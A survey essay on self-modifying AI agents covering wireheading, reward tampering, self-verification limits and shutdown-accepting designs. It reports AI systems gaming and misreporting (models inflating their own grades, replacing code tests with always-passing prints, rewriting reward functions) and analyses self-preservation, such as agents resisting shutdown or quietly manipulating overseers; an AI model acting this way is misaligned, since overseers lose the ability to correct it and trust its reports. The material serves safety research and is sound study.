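A loss that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99. It must choose between a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and 0 afterwards, or 0 for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. At 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. At 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

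These reassuring bounds also assume perfect optimisation. If an agent has wrong beliefs and also optimises slightly imperfectly, the exponential term returns. This suggests that controlling how an agent chooses its successors is more urgent than perfecting its knowledge, at least if it is meant to run for a long time.

### The delusion box

Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover wireheading. A realistic agent that plays chess for reward would refuse to change its utility function, but it could alter the chess program to report a win after every move.

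In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model the possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change those observations. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

The first is a reinforcement learner, which can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r if it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not trying it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if we assume the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), if not earlier, and this threshold rises with r. An agent that earns 0.6 by playing chess without the box will use it by the time it is about 71%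 sure the box exists.

An agent whose goal is to bring about some observation uses the box to fake it, which is quicker than achieving it. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly sets the box to produce something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not consistently use the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent is also of limited use to designers, most of whom want an agent to do something other than learn.

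Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can be either the reinforcement learner's own or that of a simpleton that always sets the box to show 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when its own code is intact. Its utility at each step then equals that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, so the two behave identically if both know how the environment works. Everitt and colleagues describe the same worst case for the hedonistic agent, but here the agent reaches it without changing its goals.

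Requiring the agent to prove that every change to its code is an improvement, as the proposed Gödel machine design does, would not help either, because using the box does improve the agent's utility as measured by its utility function.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Ring and Orseau's box covers only false observations. An agent may also be able to change the program that turns observations into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses both problems with diagrams of cause and effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Designers can therefore remove the reason by removing the path. A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a reason, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

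In a small grid example of changes to the reward program, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

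The first remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward program, as the realistic and ignorant agents do. The realistic agent of 2016 also predicts how its successors will behave. It stays away from the tiles, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward program will guide all its later actions, like the ignorant agent, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. The user corrects it, and it then collects diamonds.

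The indifference that looked like a defect in 2016 allows the correction here. According to Everitt and colleagues' 2019 analysis, the choice between an agent that plans for changes to its reward program and one that ignores them depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects the program from accidents or that users can change it. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a common learning algorithm, because SARSA may naturally produce agents that plan for the change and Q-learning agents that ignore it.

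Another remedy is to have the agent treat the user's actions as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user to learn what they want. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may seek more than the user is willing to give, and could interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes.

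False observations need a different remedy. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens, and the reward program counts them as real. Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees, because an agent that put the pictures there knows they aren't diamonds. This works only if the reward program reads the agent's beliefs correctly. A network might represent 90% confidence in some fact as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and (0.1, 0.9) after it, and a program that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour.

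Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, combining these remedies leaves the agent no reason to tamper in either way. I find the diagrams more useful for spotting a missing assumption than for certifying a real system, since someone has to draw every arrow that matters. The remedies also leave open how to specify a good reward.

### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simple form of reward tampering on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news stories in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds, and in every round the training algorithm raised the probability of outputs that earned more reward than usual.

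The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the reward was an external score for the answer. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the model's control over its reward.

Before running the experiment, Africa and Ting proved a result much like the one for the delusion box. If an action always yields a reward of 1 and honest work yields at most r < 1, then taking that action for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and each step of honest work earns the agent at least 1 − r less than the action would. The agent's best strategy is therefore to give itself the maximum reward at every step.

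The clearest results came from summarisation. In Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in Control. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, against 0.55 in Honest. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounted for more than half of the inflation, and control over the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews the inflation was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that cheating is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, but part of the difference could be arithmetic, because a model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

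The theory correctly predicts the final grades but describes the process less well. The agents in the theorems compare possible futures and choose one, while these models only needed to produce high grades by chance, which the training algorithm then reinforced. The experimenters gave the models control of the reward, so they didn't have to discover a way to tamper, and they changed neither the reward program nor their own goals. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and cheating as two sources of reward. But a correct answer earned nothing in Selfgrade, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability that training didn't discourage.

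Other experiments come closer to the 2019 analysis. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could edit the tests for their own code replaced the checks with print statements that always pass. The researchers chose this set-up to make cheating easy to study, and say production systems don't usually allow it. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did this less than 1% of the time, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), but further training didn't eliminate it. The review adds that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

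A more capable system might tamper with its reward mechanism only after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such a system to a bear cub that behaves well for fish until it grows strong enough to take them. The system may work out that its rewards always came from a particular mechanism, and conclude that the mechanism is what it values. A realistic agent's tendency to keep its present goals would then not prevent tampering, because seizing the mechanism would best serve those goals.

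## An agent that must verify its successor before building it

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goals partly because it knows what every modification will do. In practice, an agent would have to find this out before modifying itself, and the strictest way is to require a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after finding such a proof.

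### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms about the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and its utility function. For example, an axiom might be that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, and it accounts for the resources used for computing, including the proof search.

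The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. This standard is demanding because the unchanged machine would keep searching and might find something better. Suppose a chess robot wins 60 games a week and finds a rewrite that would raise this to 70 but end its ability to improve. If the unchanged robot would soon find a rewrite that raises it to 90, it can't prove that making the first one now is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

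Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and a real machine must also ignore those it can't prove in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But this seems to overlook testing. Engineers don't prove that a new chess program is stronger, but have it play a thousand games against the old one. A proof also depends on its axioms. If the hardware axioms leave out a faulty memory chip, a change the machine has proved to be an improvement may not be one on the actual computer.

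### Why an agent can't vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

Another difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 while studying "tiling" agents. These agents approve successors built to the same pattern, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a robot acts only when it has proved, in some formal system S, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but has a faster processor. The successor will think of actions that the robot can't foresee, so the robot can't check them one by one. It has to argue in general terms:

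1. The successor takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The robot can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is the claim that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true, at least about safety. The robot reasons in S, so it has to prove line 2 in S.

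Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It states that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S already proves P. This holds for any statement P and any system S that can handle basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if S proves L, then P". S can express L because it can encode sentences and proofs as numbers. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation line by line. It runs roughly as follows:

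1. Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then P". S can also check its own proofs, so it proves "S proves L". From these two statements, S proves P.
2. S can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S proves "if S proves P, then P". Combining this with step 2, S proves "if S proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is L, so S has proved L.
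5. By step 1, S proves P.

Let P be "opening the valve is safe". The robot can prove that it may rely on a successor's proof of P only if it can prove P itself, so it would first have to do the reasoning it wanted to delegate. The robot also cannot adopt a system that proves line 2 for every statement, because those statements include "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, that system would prove 0 = 1, and because it would be inconsistent, it would approve any successor.

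The problem arises even when the successor is no cleverer than the agent that builds it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. The assistant reports a proof of the statement that would permit some action. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons and how a check of the proof will turn out, but it still can't act until it has checked every line. The machine can't fully rely on its own reasoning either. It may have a short proof that a proof of some statement P exists, but it can't conclude P from that, and the proof of P may be too long for any computer to write out.

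A Gödel machine may face the same obstacle, because the value of leaving its code unchanged depends on rewrites that its searcher would make later based on further proofs.

### Trust that runs out

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. In one hierarchy of such systems, level 0 is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Level 1 adds axioms stating that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same for level 1, and so on. A robot that reasons at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. The level 0 robot can't approve a successor this way, so designers who start at level 100 get 100 generations of successors.

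No robot in the line can restore the lost levels, because a successor with a stronger mathematical system than its builder's is even harder to verify. The process is supposed to make agents more capable, and the successors may have better hardware and faster algorithms, but each has a weaker mathematical system than the one before.

An agent could instead trust any successor that resembles it, without needing a reason. Suppose its task is to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it doesn't press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, and no version ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A solution has to let agents trust their successors, but only when they have a good reason to.

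One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions is an endless chain of systems. The nth system proves that the next one is sound provided that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. A computer can check this condition for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next, and the chain never reaches a bottom level. The chain avoids contradiction because no system in it can prove that the condition holds for every n. But each system also proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. An agent might function despite one false belief about some enormous number, but it would be strange to base a safety guarantee on a system that proves falsehoods.

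The other construction keeps a single system and adds a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. The robot acts if it can prove that the result will be safe for κ steps. When a successor proves a statement about κ, the robot may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Building the successor takes one step, and the successor then stays safe for κ − 1 more, which makes κ in total. The robot can therefore approve a successor that uses the same system. Since κ can stand for any whole number, the guarantee can cover any finite number of steps, but the robot never proves that it will be safe for ever. A goal with no deadline is hard to fit into this scheme.

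### Changing the logic

The easiest repair is to change the rule for acting and leave the logic alone. Designers can add a rule that whenever P would permit an action, "S proves P" permits it too. The machine can then act on its assistant's proofs. Weaver shows that this isn't enough in two further cases.

In one of them, the machine needs to establish that some property A holds for every number, but has proved only that S can prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately. No consistent system of this kind can always infer the general statement from this. Let A(n) mean that n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that each A(n) is provable in S. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check confirms it. If n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could then infer that A holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system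 of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In the other case, the machine has proved "either P is true or S proves P". Either half would permit the action on its own, but the machine may not be able to prove either one.

Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The extended system can infer "P is assertible" from P, but not P from "P is assertible". Weaver proves that this system can show that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent with permission to act on assertible statements can therefore act on its assistant's proofs and handle both difficult cases. Weaver also proves that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

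This approach requires the agent to use a weaker logic. The agent can't assume that a statement about assertibility is either true or false, and it can't infer that assertible statements are true. If it could do either, it could derive a contradiction from the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". So the designers can see that acting on assertible statements is safe if the original system is sound, but the agent has to trust them on this.

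Ahrenbach changes a different part of the argument by dropping the assumption that an agent always knows what it knows. Standard logics of knowledge, which game theorists also use, include this assumption and also assume that what an agent knows is true. If the agent can form sentences about itself, Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge, and these logics then imply that it knows every statement, true or false. In Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics, the derivation above fails at step 1, where S checks its own proofs.

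Such an agent seems realistic, since people often know things without being sure that they do. But this helps only if the agent's beliefs aren't just the theorems of an ordinary formal system, which can always confirm its own proofs. Ahrenbach also doesn't show that an agent with this logic would approve a successor. Löb's theorem is also useful for getting programs to cooperate, which a later section covers.

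### Trust as a probability

An agent that works with probabilities can build a successor if the expected result is good enough, without proving that the successor is always right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, but add that he didn't show they would preserve their design. They sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent decides in advance how to respond to anything it might observe.

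The agent still has to predict what its later self will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, allows this prediction to be wrong by a small amount ε. The error carries through to the final result without growing, but it is a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The agent also needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* point to logical inductors, a 2016 proposal for agents that form probabilistic beliefs about their own theorems.

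Probabilistic trust does not provide certainty, and the remaining risk recurs with every generation. It still looks like the most promising of these approaches because real AI systems seldom prove anything about their successors.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Developers can put a separate automatic check, or gate, between a proposed change and the running system, instead of letting the agent judge its own successor. The gate may be a set of tests, a reward model or another AI that reviews code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if it has to work for all programs and always give an answer.

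They give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program prints 0, so it scores 0, and somebody has a perfect gate. Someone could then write a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies, printing 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The candidate can contain a full description of itself because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory.

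If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate is no better than the current program. If the gate rejects it, the candidate is a real improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so a perfect gate can't exist. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided some program scores higher than another.

Several natural ways of relaxing the problem don't help:

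- A search procedure might only have to find one improvement among the proposals whenever there is one. The source of the proposals can defeat it by offering a candidate that does the opposite of what the search concludes.
- A gate might make random choices and be wrong at most a third of the time. Someone could then calculate its exact probability of accepting each candidate, accept whenever this is at least 1/2, and so obtain a perfect gate.
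- Developers might hide the gate's code. This makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and an agent that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure that always halts. It also doesn't show that people make good gates.

The proof shows only that each gate fails somewhere, and it uses a contrived candidate. Either half of the requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never lets in a bad change. A Gödel machine is a more useful gate of this type. If its axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate that relies on proofs in a fixed system misses infinitely many others. Missing an improvement means losing some performance, while a bad change may affect every later version,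 so it seems better for developers to accept a gate that is too strict.

### A score that rises while performance falls

A perfect gate becomes possible if developers limit what it has to evaluate. Suppose each candidate gets at most T steps to answer, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run them all and compare the results. The contrary candidate now scores 0, because it has to run the gate before it can answer, and the gate takes longer than T steps.

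But the gate is now perfect only with respect to the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a gate of this kind would accept, although each makes the program worse. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
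| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate's score counts the speedup but not the breakage, because the program was already too slow at the broken task to score on it. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can do only half of what it could do at first. This happens even though nobody is trying to cheat and no program refers to itself.

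This seems more important in practice than the impossibility proof, because almost every real test has a time limit. A simple partial remedy is for developers to occasionally repeat the tests with a longer limit, so that the slow solutions count again and the loss becomes visible. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast performance could fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

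The example shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites some evidence that it happens. In work by Song and colleagues, the scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness on an external measure falls.

### When improvements destroy the ability to learn

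Testing has a further weakness if the agent can also change what kinds of things it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive at each point. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility.

A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, even one decided by coin tosses. So a perfect score on those ten points is no evidence of how the agent will do on an eleventh. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. An agent that keeps raising the degree can always fit its data perfectly without necessarily learning anything.

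Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough data, the agent will probably come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because the combined set may still have infinite VC dimension. If it does, a better learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee.

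The agents in this model make a change only after proving that it raises their utility, much as a Gödel machine does. This requirement doesn't prevent harmful changes, because utility depends on a finite amount of data, and a change that provably raises it can still worsen performance on everything outside that data. If the utility function also rewards flexibility for its own sake, and the agent can always find a more flexible version of itself that fits its data at least as well, it can keep making such changes forever.

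To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose flexibility the developers have capped in advance, and it must make clearly fewer errors on data held back from training. Suppose error rates measured on that data are accurate to within 3 percentage points, and the developers want every accepted change to reduce the true error rate by at least 2 points. Both the old and the new measurement may be off by 3 points, so the measured improvement must be at least 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points. If the agent starts with a true error rate of 30% and the best rule in the family has 10%, it can make at most ten changes, because each one removes at least 2 of the 20 points between them.

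The result assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent that acts in the world. An agent may also still learn well without the guarantee, since large neural networks often do well on new data even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels. The gate protects the agent only as long as the agent can't change it, and an agent that would gain from a weaker gate has a reason to weaken it, so the gate needs protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to it to preserve the same cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

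### Systems that test instead of proving

Developers of working systems have given up on proof. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review programs that rewrite their own prompts, memories, weights or supporting code, and find that they rely on statistical estimates or test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's design and can rewrite the code that directs its language model, but it depends on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria.

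That dependence may be hard to remove. Most of these systems improve for a few rounds and then level off, according to Zhang and colleagues. Language models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often get worse. If a model can't reliably spot its own mistakes, it is poorly suited to verifying its successors.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure improvement and drift together. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. After each round, they calculated a drift index from changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern of its responses. They also checked whether the responses followed certain rules, such as not making up facts. They scored quality from 0 to 1.

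| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Relative gain | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved the least and drifted the most. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. The ratio of improvement to drift was highest at the start and fell within the first two or three rounds. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven rounds.

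They conclude that their safeguards worked, since drift stayed below the critical value of 0.44. But they stopped each task once its drift passed that value, which partly explains the low averages. The model also seems to have revised its answers rather than its own code or weights. The index doesn't measure goals directly, and it may count some improvements as drift, because a corrected answer differs from a wrong one in meaning and structure.

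The figures are inconsistent too. Sahoo and colleagues report that 27.5% of the tasks converged in one place and 91.5% in another. They also count 3,780 rounds, exactly 20 per task, although tasks were supposed to stop when they converged, which took about eight rounds on average. The study is a useful example of what to measure, but its numbers are weak evidence that self-improvement is safe.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a flaw passed from one version to the next. The system, Hyperagents, contains an agent that does tasks and another that rewrites both the first agent and its own method of making improvements. Roesner and Kohno gave it a poisoned benchmark, with tasks that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the second agent added a permanent instruction to skip checking whether a website's certificate is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction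 and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they hadn't seen before, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Such an instruction can pass a gate that only checks whether each version scores higher than the last, as long as the insecure code still passes the tests.

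## Agents designed to accept correction and shutdown

An agent that protects its goals will also protect a mistaken goal from engineers who want to fix it. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

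When an agent deals with rivals, one of them may also press its shutdown button. The agent is easy to sabotage if it obeys anyone who presses the button, but if it decides for itself whom to obey, it may disobey its owner.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, removes the agent's reason to care about the button. Designers add a correcting term to the utility function, which keeps the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of carrying on, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe it. Soares and colleagues studied a simple case. The agent makes a move a, somebody presses the button or doesn't, and the agent then makes another move. Let U_N be the utility function for its normal task and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent's overall utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S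 + θ(a) if somebody does, where

θ(a) = E[U_N | a, no press] − E[U_S | a, press]

Each E is an expected value, assuming that the agent's later move is the best one by the function in question. If the probability of a press is p, the overall expected utility of a is

(1 − p) × E[U_N | a, no press] + p × (E[U_S | a, press] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | a, no press]

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. Suppose a warehouse robot expects 100 units of utility from its work if nobody presses the button, and 20 from shutting down if somebody does. The correcting term is then 80, so the robot expects 100 either way. If blocking the button would reduce the utility of its work by one unit, the robot would expect only 99, so it leaves the button alone.

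The same calculation explains why the robot need not give its successors a working button. Suppose the shutdown code would slow a successor down by one unit of work, making it worth 99 instead of 100. The robot then leaves the code out. A successor without the code will ignore the button and earn nothing from U_S, but the correcting term rises to 100 and makes up for the loss. If the code doesn't reduce the successor's work, the robot is indifferent to including it and may drop it by accident. The robot is also unwilling to use any resources to repair a broken button, which violates the third requirement.

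Soares and colleagues noticed another flaw. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally likely, and the robot's work is worth 100 on busy days and 20 on quiet ones. If button presses are unrelated to business, the robot's expected utility given no press is 60. If the robot can get somebody to press the button on every quiet day, that figure rises to 100. The robot therefore has a reason to get itself switched off whenever there is bad news. They considered calculating the expected utility from what would have happened if something had prevented the press, which removes this incentive but leaves the problem with successors.

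Utility indifference works the same way whether the owner or an intruder presses the button. A competitor could press it every morning without lowering the robot's utility, so the robot has no reason to guard it.

### Deferring to a human who knows better

An agent could instead want the button to work because a press gives it information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

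Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12. Acting at once is worth (10 − 12)/2 = −1 on average. If the owner knows the true value and never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If she instead makes the wrong decision one time in five, the good action goes ahead 80% of the time, which is worth 8, and the bad one goes ahead 20% of the time, which is worth −2.4. Deferring is then worth (8 − 2.4)/2 = 2.8, which is still better than acting at once (−1) or switching off (0).

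The incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the owner never makes mistakes, the advantage of deferring over acting shrinks from 6 to 0.12 and then to zero as the robot becomes more certain. When the owner can make mistakes, the robot does better by acting without asking once it is more than about 83% sure. A robot will therefore become less willing to defer as its confidence grows, whether it has learned its owner's preferences well or is confident for bad reasons.

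Thorstad argues that a shutdown request should lower the agent's confidence, because people who ask a machine to stop usually have a reason. But the drop may be too small to make the agent comply. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good when the fallible owner presses the switch, its confidence should fall by Bayes' rule to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The action still has an expected value of about 3.2, so the robot would rather ignore her. If it had started at 80%, the press would have reduced its confidence to 50% and it would have accepted the shutdown. An emphatic warning of catastrophe would lower its confidence more than an ordinary press, but only if the robot thinks the person giving it is reliable.

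Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the result also requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The result can also fail when the robot and its owner have different information. If the robot has privately learned that the action is worth +10, but the owner knows only the even odds, she will switch it off, so the robot gets 10 by acting and 0 by deferring.

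*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines what happens when an agent is no longer uncertain about its goal. If such an agent also expects no benefit from correction, it treats human override as a setback. A goal of promoting human welfare stops it from killing people, but not from quietly influencing those who control its off switch. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves a million. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, and gaining control of the overseers harms only them, even destroying all ten people's welfare reduces the total by only one part in 100,000. The conclusion depends on those assumptions, but it suggests that good intentions are a weak substitute for uncertainty about the goal.

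This is the first approach so far that lets an agent treat an intruder differently from its owner. The robot treats a saboteur as it would anyone whose decisions carry little information about the action's value. At 80% confidence, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than about 23% of the time. But it applies the same rule to an owner whom it wrongly believes to err that often.

### Having no preference about how long to run

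Both designs so far use a single utility scale, on which an agent is almost never exactly neutral about shutdown. If a short run and a long run are equally good, any small improvement to the long one gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that the theorems behind this problem assume complete preferences, and proposes training agents to have incomplete ones instead.

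Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. In Thornley's sense, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

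Lacking a preference in this way differs from being indifferent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, which must have different utilities. A POST agent likewise never prefers a long life to a short one, however much the long life is improved, so its designers do not need a correcting term to keep the two balanced.

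Omohundro expected self-improving agents to remove gaps like these from their preferences, because the gaps leave the agents open to exploitation. Suppose an agent holds A+, which it prefers to A, and lacks a preference between B and either of them. A trader offers it B in exchange for A+, then A in exchange for B. If the agent decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it ends up with A a quarter of the time, although it could have kept A+.

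Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, so after giving up A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's choice between A and B then depends on what it held earlier. Thornley doesn't need to settle that dispute, because designers only need an agent that can be trained to behave this way. An agent that does so loses nothing by leaving its preferences incomplete. Armstrong's "unlosing" agent works in much the same way. Thornley's reply seems sound, but it requires designers to train another disposition, which a self-modifying agent would also have to keep.

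A more immediate worry is that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never regards any length as certain or impossible. It chooses between lotteries that allow the same lengths with different probabilities. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up a paperclip to make shutdown less likely:

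| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
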